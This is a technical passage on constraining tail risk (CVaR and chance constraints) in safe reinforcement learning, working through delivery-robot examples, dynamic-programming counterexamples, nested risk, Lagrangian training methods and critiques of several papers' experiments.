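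Even within finance, some researchers think that subadditivity can be too permissive. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) considers insurers that must hold capital in proportion to their measured risk. A subadditive rule can let two insurers hold less capital in total after they merge, which can increase the risk of losses beyond that capital. The paper finds that VaR avoids this at a suitable confidence level. The argument depends on a reserve that absorbs losses, so it could apply to a fleet of robots that shares spare batteries, but not to collisions with people, for which no reserve exists.

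### When to limit the probability instead

If a failure either happens or does not, CVaR adds nothing to a chance constraint. Let F be 1 if an episode fails and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of failure. For p up to α,

CVaR(F) = p/α

so requiring CVaR(F) ≤ 0.1 at α = 0.05 is just another way of requiring p ≤ 0.005. Chow and colleagues likewise consider a limit on VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot's collision with an obstacle. They prefer CVaR where an unlikely event can still be very expensive, as in finance.

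A failure probability is also the better target when the cost assigned to a failure is arbitrary. The CVaR of the rare catastrophe is 2 only because the catastrophe was assigned a cost of 1,000. At a cost of 100,000, the CVaR would be 200. CVaR suits costs with a natural scale, such as repair bills, overheating or power-line overload, where an excess of 50 is worse than an excess of 5.

A designer can use both. The delivery robot could have a CVaR limit of 10 on wear and minor damage at α = 0.05, and a separate chance constraint on hitting a person.

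## Why tail risk is hard to compute step by step

The Bellman recursion for expected cost uses only one number for each state. That is not enough for CVaR, because whether an episode is in the worst fraction α depends on its total cost.

### A plan that stops being the best

Suppose a delivery robot finds its usual road clear on 90% of trips, which then cost nothing. On the other 10% it meets a blockage and has two options. A detour always costs 2. A shortcut costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. The numbers come from Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, who state them as rewards. With α = 0.1, the CVaR of each plan depends on when the robot calculates it:

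| Plan for a blocked road | CVaR before the trip | CVaR at the blockage |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 1.3 | 4 |

Before the trip, the worst 10% of trips are exactly the blocked ones, so the CVaR of each plan is its average cost over all blocked trips. The shortcut's CVaR is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. At the blockage, the worst 10% of remaining outcomes is the bad shortcut alone, which costs 4. A robot that plans to take the shortcut and recalculates on the way will therefore switch to the detour, which costs 2. Its CVaR measured from the start is then 2 instead of 1.3.

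A criterion is time-consistent if the plan that is best at the start is still best, by the same criterion, in every state that the plan can reach. Expected cost has this property, but the CVaR of total cost does not.

The example also shows why CVaR has no ordinary Bellman equation. If we add a third option at the blockage that costs 2 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, its CVaR there is 2, the same as the detour's. Before the trip, its CVaR is only 0.01 × 2/0.1 = 0.2. A recursion that stored one CVaR per state would give both plans the same value. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that dynamic programming fails in this way whether the agent minimizes or maximizes CVaR. Some problems have enough structure for a recursion on the original states, but most need extra information in the state or a different measure of risk.

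### Tracking the running cost

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, showed how to reduce the problem to an ordinary one with a larger state. The reduction uses the form of CVaR as a minimum over a trial threshold ν:

min over π of CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) × min over π of E[(C − ν)⁺] }

For a fixed ν, the inner problem is to minimize an expected cost, which the agent pays once, at the end, for any excess over ν. The agent can work out the excess if it keeps track of b, the part of ν that it has not yet spent. This is the budget-augmented state used for chance constraints, with ν in place of the cost limit. Without discounting, the smallest expected excess W satisfies

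Wₜ(s, b) = min over a of E[ Wₜ₊₁(s′, b − c) ]

After the last step, W is −b if b is negative and 0 otherwise. On the blocked road, the calculation for three thresholds is:

| Threshold ν | Expected excess, detour | Expected excess, shortcut | Better option | ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.3 | Shortcut | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Shortcut | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | Detour | 2 |

The minimum is 1.3, which is the correct CVaR, and the plan that achieves it is also correct. With ν fixed, the robot is minimizing an ordinary expectation, so it has no reason to change plans partway through.

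Once b is negative, each further unit of cost adds one unit to the excess, so the agent minimizes its expected remaining cost, whereas an agent under a chance constraint has no reason to limit further cost at that point.

The same state works when CVaR is a constraint. For a fixed ν below ℓ, the requirement E[(C − ν)⁺] ≤ α(ℓ − ν) is an expected-cost constraint, and any policy that meets it has a CVaR of at most ℓ.

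The method is exact, but as with the recursion for chance constraints, the planner may have to round b, and the table gets large. With 1,000 states and 200 levels of b, the table has 200,000 entries for each time step. The planner must also search over ν.

The idea of enlarging the state predates its use for CVaR, and the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it to a 1977 paper on expected utility. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, extended the CVaR method to all spectral risk measures, but the outer search is then over a function instead of a single number. If the harm in an episode is measured by its highest single-step cost instead of the total, the state can hold the highest cost so far, as in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021). More recently, *Sample Complexity for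 Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds the accumulated cost to the state to obtain its recursion.

### Tracking a changing risk level

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, tried to avoid the unbounded running cost by storing a risk level between 0 and 1. They started from a formula by Pflug and Pichler for the CVaR of a fixed policy. Without discounting, it is

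CVaR_α(cost from s) = c(s, a) + max over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) CVaR_y′(cost from s′), with y′ = α ξ(s′)

The weights ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α, and their average under P is one. In the worst-case form of CVaR, an adversary chooses these weights and may multiply the probability of any episode by at most 1/α. If the adversary uses a factor ξ(s′) on the first transition, the factor for the rest of the episode can be at most 1/(α ξ(s′)). The new level y′ is also the fraction of episodes passing through s′ that fall in the overall tail.

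On the delivery route with α = 0.1, the adversary makes the blockage ten times as likely, so it becomes certain. The CVaR level at the blockage therefore rises to 0.1 × 10 = 1. CVaR at level 1 is the average, which is 1.3 for the shortcut, so the robot should be risk-neutral at the blockage. The mistake in recalculating CVaR along the way was keeping the level at 0.1.

To find the best policy, Chow and his co-authors put the choice of action inside the recursion:

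V(s, y) = min over a of { c(s, a) + max over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }

Since y is always between 0 and 1, the same grid of levels works for any problem. They argued that the error vanishes as the grid gets finer and that a single computation gives the best policy for every α.

They tested the method on a map of 3,312 positions with 80 obstacles, using 21 levels. After planning on the original map, they simulated 400 runs in which some obstacles had moved by one position. The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 runs and the policy for α = 0.11 failed in 5, while the average cost of a successful run rose from 18.1 to 18.9. The method can produce useful policies, but they did not check whether these policies were optimal.

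### A counterexample

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that they need not be, however fine the grid. One of their examples, with the rewards rescaled into costs, has α = 0.5 and a single decision. Each episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with probability ½. State 2 always costs 4. In state 1, the agent has three actions:

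| Action in state 1 | Cost | CVaR over all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 with probability ¼, otherwise 0 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 or 2, each with probability ½ | 5.5 |

Action C is the best action. The worst half of its episodes has an average cost of 5.5, since a quarter of all episodes have a cost of 7 and another quarter have a cost of 4.

In the risk-level method, the adversary gives state 1 some level y. State 2 then gets 1 − y, because the two levels must average 0.5, and the adjusted probability of state 1 works out to y as well. The adjusted mean cost is therefore y × CVaR_y(action) + (1 − y) × 4:

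| Level y in state 1 | A | B | C | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Highest over all y | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

An action's true CVaR is the highest value in its column. The correct procedure picks the action with the lowest true CVaR, which is C at 5.5. The recursion instead takes the lowest value in each row and then the highest of those. This gives 5, at a level of 0.5, where A and B tie. No policy achieves a CVaR of 5, and A and B both have a true CVaR of 6.

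The recursion reverses the order in which the agent and the adversary move. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then chooses the worst weights against it. In the recursion, the agent sees the level first and chooses B when it is low and A when it is high. Moving second can only help the agent, so the calculated CVaR is never too high but may be too low, and underestimating risk is the dangerous error for a safety limit. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

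Pflug and Pichler's formula remains correct for evaluating a policy that ignores the level, but the error affects several later methods that use the formula to optimize policies. Hau and colleagues list an accelerated version by Stanko and Macek, safety analysis by Chapman and colleagues, work by Ding and Feinberg, a Bayesian method by Rigter and colleagues, and a motion planner for automated cars. A similar recursion for entropic value-at-risk, by Ni and Lai, is wrong even for evaluating a fixed policy. The error does not affect methods that track the running cost, or a corrected risk-level recursion for value-at-risk, in which the levels and the actions are both chosen by minimizing, so their order does not matter.

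### One risk level, three best actions

Godbout and Durand explain the failure by asking when the recursion gives the true CVaR of a policy that depends on the level. It does so exactly when someone can assign a level to every point of every episode and satisfy three conditions:

- At the end of each episode, the level equals α times the weight that the adversary gives that episode in the true CVaR.
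- At each step, the possible next levels average to the current one.
- The policy, given the assigned levels, chooses the actions that it actually took.

In the counterexample, one policy chooses B at levels up to 0.5 and A at higher levels. The recursion assigns level 0.5 to state 1, so the agent takes B. The episodes in state 1 then make up the entire worst half, so the first two conditions require level 1 there. But at level 1 this policy chooses A, which violates the third condition. The recursion gives a CVaR of 5, but the true value is 6.

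For some policies that depend on the level, the calculated CVaR equals the true CVaR. One such policy chooses C at levels of 0.5 or more and B at lower levels. Its CVaR is 5.5, and it is optimal for α = 0.5. The recursion doesn't select it because the wrong policy has a lower calculated value.

The hope of finding one policy for every α fails too. The best action in the same example changes with α, but the level in state 1 does not:

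| α | Best action | Worst fraction α of episodes | Level in state 1 | VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | B | half of the episodes in state 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | C | half of those in state 1 and half of those in state 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | A | half of those in state 1 and all of those in state 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

A single policy would have to take three different actions in state 1 at level 0.5. Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should train a separate policy for each α of interest, and they say running-cost methods already do this.

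When the state is augmented with the running cost, the inner problem does not contain α, so one table of W for all thresholds covers every α, and only the starting threshold changes. In this example, the best starting thresholds are the VaRs in the last column, 6, 4 and 0. They give three different augmented states, in which minimizing the expected excess correctly selects B, C and A, respectively. The remaining advantage of using risk levels is that their range is bounded.

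### Nested risk

Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, changed the criterion instead of the state. Static risk applies a risk measure once, to the total cost of the episode. Nested risk applies one at every step, to the immediate cost plus the risk already calculated for the next state. With CVaR as the measure and no discounting, the recursion is

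V(s) = min over a of CVaR_α( c + V(s′) )

This works on the original states. It is also time-consistent. Because CVaR is monotone, a plan that lowers the risk in a later state cannot raise it in an earlier one.

Nested CVaR is not the CVaR of the total, however. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.1, and α = 0.1. The total is 2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.18, so the static CVaR is

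(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1

The nested calculation starts with the second step. The worst 10% of that step's outcomes always have a cost of 1, so its CVaR is 1. Adding the first step's cost of 0 or 1 gives 1 or 2, and the worst 10% of these values gives a nested CVaR of 2. This is the highest possible total, although it occurs in only 1% of episodes. With ten such steps, the nested CVaR is 10, a total with a probability of one in ten billion, while the static CVaR is about 2.8.

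In the worst-case form of static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a trajectory by at most 1/α over the whole episode. Nested CVaR allows a new factor of up to 1/α at every step, which is why Chow and colleagues call nested risk very conservative.

Gagne and Dayan give a more extreme example by adding an accident to the blocked-road problem that can happen only after three further events, each with a probability of 10%. The accident has a cost of 7 and, at the start, a probability of one in 10,000. Each event makes up exactly the worst 10% of outcomes at its step, so the nested CVaR of setting out is 7. An agent that minimizes nested CVaR would therefore abandon the trip at a guaranteed cost of 6, even though the static CVaR of setting out and taking the shortcut is only about 1.4.

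Nested CVaR can also be lower than static CVaR at the same α. If the cost of state 2 in the counterexample rises from 4 to 6 and the agent takes action A, the worst half of episodes has an average cost of 7.5. In the nested calculation, state 1 has a CVaR of 0.25 × 12/0.5 = 6 and state 2 has a cost of 6, so the nested CVaR is 6. The policy meets a nested limit of 6 but exceeds even a static limit of 7, so meeting a nested limit does not guarantee that a policy meets the same static limit.

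### Which risk to constrain

An inspector can check a static limit by running many episodes and sorting their total costs, without knowing the states or the policy. A static limit also implies a chance constraint. A nested limit has neither advantage. To estimate nested CVaR, the inspector needs the distribution of outcomes from each state.

Nested risk also depends on how a designer divides time into steps. The nested CVaR is 1.1 if the two costs in the earlier example appear in the same step and 2 if they appear one after the other, although the robot and its costs are the same. Raising α can offset this, but the right correction varies with the task. Nested CVaR matches the static value at α ≈ 0.18 for two steps and α ≈ 0.35 for ten.

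The argument for nested risk is about what happens after bad luck. When a robot that minimizes static CVaR meets a blockage, it takes the shortcut, which has a 10% chance of the worst outcome. A clear road on the other nine trips in ten does not protect a pedestrian on the shortcut. A static limit of 2 allows both the shortcut and the detour, and a static limit of 1.5 allows only the shortcut. A nested limit of 2 allows only the detour.

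Gagne and Dayan found the same pattern in a simulated grid with a goal on the right, an exit on the left and lava along the bottom. Moves toward the goal were twice as likely to slip downward. At α = 0.18, the agent that planned for static CVaR kept heading for the goal even from the row above the lava, although it would have turned back if it had started there. An agent that recalculated CVaR in every state set out for the goal but gave up after slipping. The nested agent headed for the exit immediately. Gagne and Dayan computed the static policy with the 2015 risk-level method, so it may not be exactly optimal.

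Static CVaR is the better constraint for limiting harm per episode because it is the quantity the designer means to control. Nested risk is better if the robot's behaviour must be defensible from each state it reaches, whatever happened before. Under a static limit, time inconsistency is a problem for a controller that replans from scratch at every step, like the delivery robot that switched to the detour, but not for a robot that follows a fixed policy and keeps track of b.

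## Training a policy under a CVaR constraint

For a fixed threshold ν, a limit on the CVaR of total cost is an expected-cost constraint, so the usual training methods apply. The best ν is unknown in advance, so Chow and colleagues learn it along with the policy parameters θ and the Lagrange multiplier λ.

### Three updates at three speeds

Let R be the total reward of an episode. Chow and colleagues minimize an expected cost instead of maximizing a reward, but with the signs changed their Lagrangian is

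L(θ, ν, λ) = E[R] − λ ( ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/α − ℓ )

The bracket contains the minimum formula for CVaR, less the limit ℓ. Training raises L by changing θ and ν, and lowers it by changing λ. In each round the agent runs a batch of episodes and makes three updates with step sizes η₁, η₂ and η₃:

ν ← ν − η₁ λ (1 − share of episodes with C ≥ ν, divided by α)

θ ← θ + η₂ × average of [ score × (R − (λ/α)(C − ν)⁺) ]

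λ ← λ + η₃ ( ν + average of (C − ν)⁺/α − ℓ )

The update for ν raises it when more than a fraction α of episodes have a cost of at least ν and lowers it when fewer do, so ν moves toward the VaR. The update for θ is an ordinary policy gradient, except that it subtracts a penalty from the reward of each episode whose cost is above ν. The multiplier rises while the estimated CVaR is above ℓ.

Suppose α = 0.05, ν = 10, λ = 0.5 and ℓ = 10, and in a batch of 100 episodes three have costs of 12, 20 and 40 while the rest have costs below 10. Only 3% of episodes reach ν, which is less than α, so ν falls. Each unit of cost above ν carries a penalty of λ/α = 0.5/0.05 = 10, so the three episodes receive penalties of 20, 100 and 300 and the other 97 receive none. The excess averages 0.42 over the batch, which makes the CVaR estimate 10 + 0.42/0.05 = 18.4. This is above ℓ, so λ rises. The CVaR of the batch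 is the minimum of this estimate over ν, so an inaccurate ν can make the estimate too high but never too low.

All three step sizes shrink during training, most slowly for ν and fastest for λ. This gives ν time to settle near the VaR of the current policy before the policy changes much, and gives the policy time to adapt before the multiplier λ changes much.

### What a local optimum promises

Chow and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the policy converges to a local optimum of the constrained problem. They assume that episodes have a bounded length, that action probabilities vary smoothly with θ, and that some policy stays strictly below the limit. At a local optimum, no small change to θ earns more reward within the limit, but a very different policy may be much better. The theorem does not specify how many episodes convergence takes, and policies during training may exceed the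 limit.

In the blocked-road problem, an agent can get stuck on the detour. Suppose the robot minimizes CVaR at α = 0.1, currently takes the detour, and has ν = 1.9. Only the 10% of trips with a blockage cost more than 1.9, so the update for ν is zero. At the blockage, the detour costs 2, which exceeds ν by 0.1. The shortcut has a 10% chance of costing 4, so its expected excess is 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21, and the policy gradient favours the detour. The CVaR therefore stays at 2, although taking the shortcut would lower it to 1.3. Sampling noise might push ν below 1.78, where the shortcut has the smaller expected excess, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

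### Buying a good and choosing advertisements

In the main experiment, a buyer has to purchase a good within 20 steps. The price starts at 1 and at each step doubles with probability 0.65 or halves. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.95. The CVaR limit is 3 at α = 0.05, and the chance constraint limits the probability of a cost of 3 or more to 5%. Chow and colleagues also tested actor-critic versions, which use the budget-augmented state and a learned value function. They ran each trained policy for 10,000 episodes:

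| Training method | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 1.343 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 4.006 |

Both versions met the CVaR constraint, but it raised the policy-gradient agent's mean cost by 70% and left its CVaR a full unit below the limit. The policy in the last row shows how the chance and CVaR constraints differ. Its VaR of 2.300 is well within the chance constraint, but its worst 5% of episodes average 4.006.

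Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their policy leaves some slack in the constraint, which they attribute to local optimality. They suggest using up the slack by combining this policy with the unconstrained one, arguing from the convexity of CVaR. That argument fails if the agent picks one of the two policies at random for each episode, because such a mixture can have a higher CVaR than either policy. Some mixture still meets the limit exactly, but the designer has to find it by measurement.

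The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret. The paper gives the purchase price as the larger of 5 and the current price, but then no policy could average less than about 3. If 5 was meant as a cap, buying immediately costs exactly 1, better than every policy in the table on both measures.

The other experiment used a simulator that Adobe had trained on real visitors to a company's website. The agent chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 steps, using 31 features of each user, and received a reward of 1 for each click. The constraint required an average of at least 0.12 discounted clicks among the worst 5% of users. Chow and colleagues report that the constraint raised this tail average from 0.037 to 0.126 and lowered the overall average from 0.396 to 0.287.

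These figures can't be averages over the worst 5% of users. A user who clicks at all contributes at least 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75, so with an overall average of 0.287, more than 60% of users never click and the worst 5% must average zero. The reported values would fit an average over the worst 95%, so the experiment is not evidence that the method controls a 5% tail.

### Few useful episodes

When ν is close to the VaR, only about a fraction α of episodes incurs a penalty. At α = 0.05, about five episodes in a batch of 100 do, and each one's excess is multiplied by 20, which makes the gradient noisy. The reward part of the gradient still uses every episode. If CVaR is the objective and there is no separate reward, the other 95 episodes contribute nothing to the gradient.

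Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, study that second problem. Earlier methods on the budget-augmented state charge the whole excess at the end of an episode, which leaves the agent to work out which of its actions caused it. Kim and Min spread the charge over the steps by learning two functions. They state them for rewards, but in terms of cost, with b as the unspent part of ν, the functions are:

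- g(s, b), the probability that the remaining cost will exceed b
- f(s, b), the expected remaining cost, counted only in episodes where it exceeds b

The expected excess is f − bg. For the shortcut at the blockage with b = 1, g is 0.1 and f is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which gives an excess of 0.3. Both functions have a recursion:

g(s, b) = E[ g(s′, b − c) ]

f(s, b) = E[ c g(s′, b − c) + f(s′, b − c) ]

The term c g(s′, b − c) counts each cost when it occurs, weighted by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail, so every step of every episode provides a training signal. The agent learns f and g for each action and picks the action with the smallest f − bg.

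Kim and Min tested the method at α = 0.1 on two small problems, maximizing the average reward of the worst 10% of episodes. In the first, the agent chooses twice between a safe payoff and a risky continuation. The method reached a CVaR of 2.45, compared with 1.96 for a policy that maximizes the mean and a best possible value of 2.50. The second is an 8 × 10 grid on which 30% of moves go in a wrong direction. Reaching the goal earns about 50 and hitting an obstacle loses about 50. The method reached −55.84, compared with −58.37 for the mean-maximizing policy and an optimum of −53.34, which is half of the possible improvement. An older method that penalizes the excess at the end learned less steadily on both problems.

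Both tests stored f and g in tables, and Kim and Min leave neural networks to future work. Their proofs also assume that no single total has a positive probability. Many safety benchmarks break that assumption because they count each unsafe step as exactly 1.

### Too little exploration

An agent that learns only from its worst episodes can also miss good strategies. If it finds a successful route but its worst 10% of episodes stay the same, its CVaR doesn't change, so training doesn't reinforce the route. Researchers call this "blindness to success".

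Kim and Min counter it by drawing the starting threshold at random around the current best estimate, so that the agent takes more risk in some episodes and less in others. The spread shrinks to zero during training. On the grid, agents that started from scratch failed to find good routes with or without random thresholds. Agents whose functions were first fitted to data from a mean-maximizing policy did find good routes, and random thresholds made these agents faster and more consistent.

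Overestimating cost is the usual obstacle to exploration under a constraint. An agent that wrongly estimates an unfamiliar route to be dangerous avoids it and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate policy to collect data. The method trains several critics for reward and for cost, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliarity. When exploring, the agent uses a reward estimate somewhat above the critics' average and an estimate of the cost's CVaR somewhat below their average. It then shifts its usual action in the direction that looks best under these estimates, by a limited distance that shrinks to zero during training. It also gives cost less weight when the optimistic CVaR is below the limit.

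Their maze has two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long route always costs 4. With a limit of 5 on the CVaR at α = 0.05, only the long route is allowed. They trained each method ten times and counted how often it learned to take the long route:

| Probability of a guard | Expected-cost constraint | CVaR constraint (WCSAC) | CVaR constraint with optimism |
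|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The expected-cost agents took the short route, whose mean cost of 4.7 or 3.8 is within the limit. When the ordinary CVaR agents failed, they took neither route. Optimism raised successes from 9 to 18 out of 20. But McCarthy and colleagues had placed a bonus on the way to the long route, which helped every method somewhat.

The gains were smaller on standard tasks. On PointGoal1, the benchmark for navigating among hazards, with a limit of 10 and α = 0.25, optimism raised the average reward from 32.1 to 32.8, well within the variation between runs. On the harder PointButton1, where a robot has to press buttons, it raised the reward from 10.1 to 11.2, but the CVaR also rose from 11.4 to 12.7, further above the limit. In a simulated building with random power cuts, both methods met the limit and the optimistic one got somewhat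 more reward.

An agent that is optimistic about cost tries actions that may turn out to be dangerous. McCarthy and colleagues say their method does not guarantee safety during training, so it is better suited to a simulator than to a physical robot. The same four authors also published a journal article, *Conditional Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Separating the threshold from the policy

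In the blocked-road example, the agent gets stuck because it adjusts ν and the policy together. Kim and colleagues separate the two adjustments for all spectral risk measures. They approximate the measure's weights by a step function with M levels, which has M − 1 thresholds instead of CVaR's one. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, and CVaR needs only two levels and has no approximation error.

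The inner problem is to find the best policy for given thresholds, where the state includes the accumulated cost. Each update mainly raises reward if the policy meets the constraints, and otherwise mainly lowers a cost whose constraint is broken. Kim and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the best policy for those thresholds if the enlarged state space and the action space are finite, the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, and some policy meets all the constraints by a positive margin.

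The outer problem is to choose the thresholds. Following a gradient could again end in a local optimum, so Kim and colleagues keep a probability distribution over candidate thresholds. Training shifts probability toward the thresholds whose policies have the highest reward after a large penalty for violations. On the blocked road, such a method would try both ν = 1 and ν = 1.9 and find that the first leads to a CVaR of 1.3 and the second to 2. With finitely many candidates, the distribution converges to the best of them. Kim and colleagues describe this as the first method guaranteed to converge to a global optimum under risk constraints, but the guarantee covers only problems small enough to solve with tables.

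They tested neural-network versions on four navigation tasks and on two-legged and four-legged robots with three constraints each, using CVaR at α = 0.25 and five runs per task. In every task, their method earned the most reward among the methods that met the limits. They suggest that its optimality guarantee is the likely reason. This explanation is doubtful because the guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and because they removed the accumulated cost from the state to make the comparison fair.

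Another test compared policies trained under different risk measures but with similar average costs, over 500 episodes each. CVaR produced the widest gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile. Measures that give more weight to the most extreme costs produced a narrower gap.

### When the Lagrangian gives the right answer

Replacing a constraint with a penalty can change the best achievable value. Lee and colleagues object that earlier work, including that of Chow and colleagues, does not show how the solution of the CVaR Lagrangian relates to the original problem. They partly answer this question for optimized certainty equivalents, the family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

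With ν fixed, the objective and constraints are ordinary expected sums, so the zero-gap theorem for expected-cost constraints applies as long as some policy strictly satisfies the constraints. Lee and colleagues then search over ν in an outer loop. They prove that this finds the true optimum if the same condition holds for every ν in some region around the best one. For a neural network that can approximate any policy to within ε, the remaining gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). It is still unknown whether the full problem has a zero gap without the extra condition on ν near the optimum.

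Because Lee and colleagues measure risk over individual steps, a CVaR limit at α = 0.05 applies to the worst 5% of steps, whichever episodes they come from. This CVaR is the same for a robot that spends one whole episode in a hundred in a forbidden area as for one that spends 1% of every episode there. The same argument should work for total cost with ν fixed if the policy uses the budget-augmented state.

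This ordering takes more computation because every change to ν or λ requires a nearly optimal policy, whereas Chow and colleagues update ν fastest. When gradients are noisy, the bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε now measures how close the result must be to a stationary point. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 256.

In experiments on four navigation tasks, the constrained agents incurred no cost, while unconstrained agents had average costs between 38 and 207. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on one task and from 60.2 to 39.2 on another, and rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on a third. The averages cover only the last ten episodes, and ten episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation probability of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

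### Checking a navigation policy after training

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to cross a 10-metre arena with eight obstacles. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle has a cost of 1, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. The CVaR limit is 10 at α = 0.1. They adapted the method to TD3, a standard algorithm that reuses stored experience. Their update for ν compares α with the share of recent episodes whose cost exceeds ν, as Chow and colleagues' does.

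However, the paper's multiplier update raises λ when ν plus the average cost exceeds the limit, rather than when the CVaR does. On the delivery robot's fast route, ν would be about 0 and the average cost 1.5, so λ would fall even though the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 15. The paper reports average costs but not the CVaR, so it does not show whether the policies met the limit.

After training, He and colleagues checked the policy at each state that the robot visited. A program called POLAR computes guaranteed bounds on the actions that the network can choose when each input may be off by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine actions within these bounds over one control interval, and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. Only the action bounds are guaranteed, and the paper says that the method does not prove the safety of the whole system. The method takes about 2.5 seconds per state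 and requires a very small network, with hidden layers of 26 units.

The table gives averages over five training runs:

| Method | Limits | Success | Collisions | Average cost | States that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | expected cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | expected cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
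| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| He and colleagues | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

The comparison between methods doesn't clearly support He et al.'s view that the CVaR constraint explains their result, because the other two CVaR methods had more collisions than RCPO, which limits only the expected cost. Per-method results with different values of α, which sets the size of the tail, are better evidence. In He et al.'s method, the collision rate fell from 12% when the tail contained 90% of episodes to 10% when it contained 50% and 1.7% when it contained 10%.

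They also argue that the check reveals risks that average cost doesn't show, since RCPO has the lowest average cost but fewer passing states than their method. Yet unconstrained TD3 has more passing states than RCPO and almost four times as many collisions. The share of passing states also didn't track collisions on a physical Clearpath Jackal robot. Over 500 trials, collisions rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8.0%, while the share of states that passed the check changed only from 99.1% to 99.2%.

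## Learning the whole distribution of cost

The method of Chow and colleagues learns about CVaR from whole episodes, and only a fraction α of them reaches the tail. A distributional cost critic learns from every step instead. For each state and action it predicts the distribution of the remaining cost Z, from which an algorithm can compute a quantile, a violation probability or a CVaR. The distributional Bellman equation links the predictions for successive states:

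Z(s, a) ≐ c(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′)

The sign ≐ means that both sides have the same distribution, and a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state s′.

If a robot takes the shortcut whenever its road is blocked, the equation gives its cost, as seen before the trip, as 0 with probability 0.9, 1 with probability 0.09 and 4 with probability 0.01. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 1.3, the correct value, which a recursion with only one CVaR per state could not produce. Keswani and colleagues recall that, for a fixed policy, each application of the equation shrinks the distance between any two guesses at the distribution by the factor γ, so repeated application converges to the true distribution.

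The equation evaluates a policy but does not choose one. A robot that picks the action with the lowest CVaR of remaining cost will still switch to the detour at the blockage. Yang et al. and Keswani et al. both update their policies this way, penalizing the CVaR of the remaining cost in each state. Neither method tracks the cost already incurred, so a robot that has used 14 units of a limit of 15 acts as if it had all 15 left. Both methods therefore control something other than the CVaR of an episode's total cost.

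### Quantile regression

A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so many critics output M quantiles, whose levels are usually the midpoints of M equal slices of probability. The VaR at tail fraction α is the quantile at level p = 1 − α.

To learn a quantile from samples, the critic minimizes an asymmetric loss. For an estimate θ and a sampled cost z, the loss is

p (z − θ) if z ≥ θ, and (1 − p)(θ − z) if z < θ

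At p = 0.9, an estimate that is one unit too low has a loss of 0.9, and one that is a unit too high has a loss of 0.1. If θ rises slightly, the loss falls at rate p for samples above θ and grows at rate 1 − p for samples below it. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − p) P(Z < θ) − p P(Z ≥ θ) = P(Z < θ) − p

The slope is negative when less than a fraction p of outcomes lies below θ and positive when more than p does, so the minimum is at the p-quantile.

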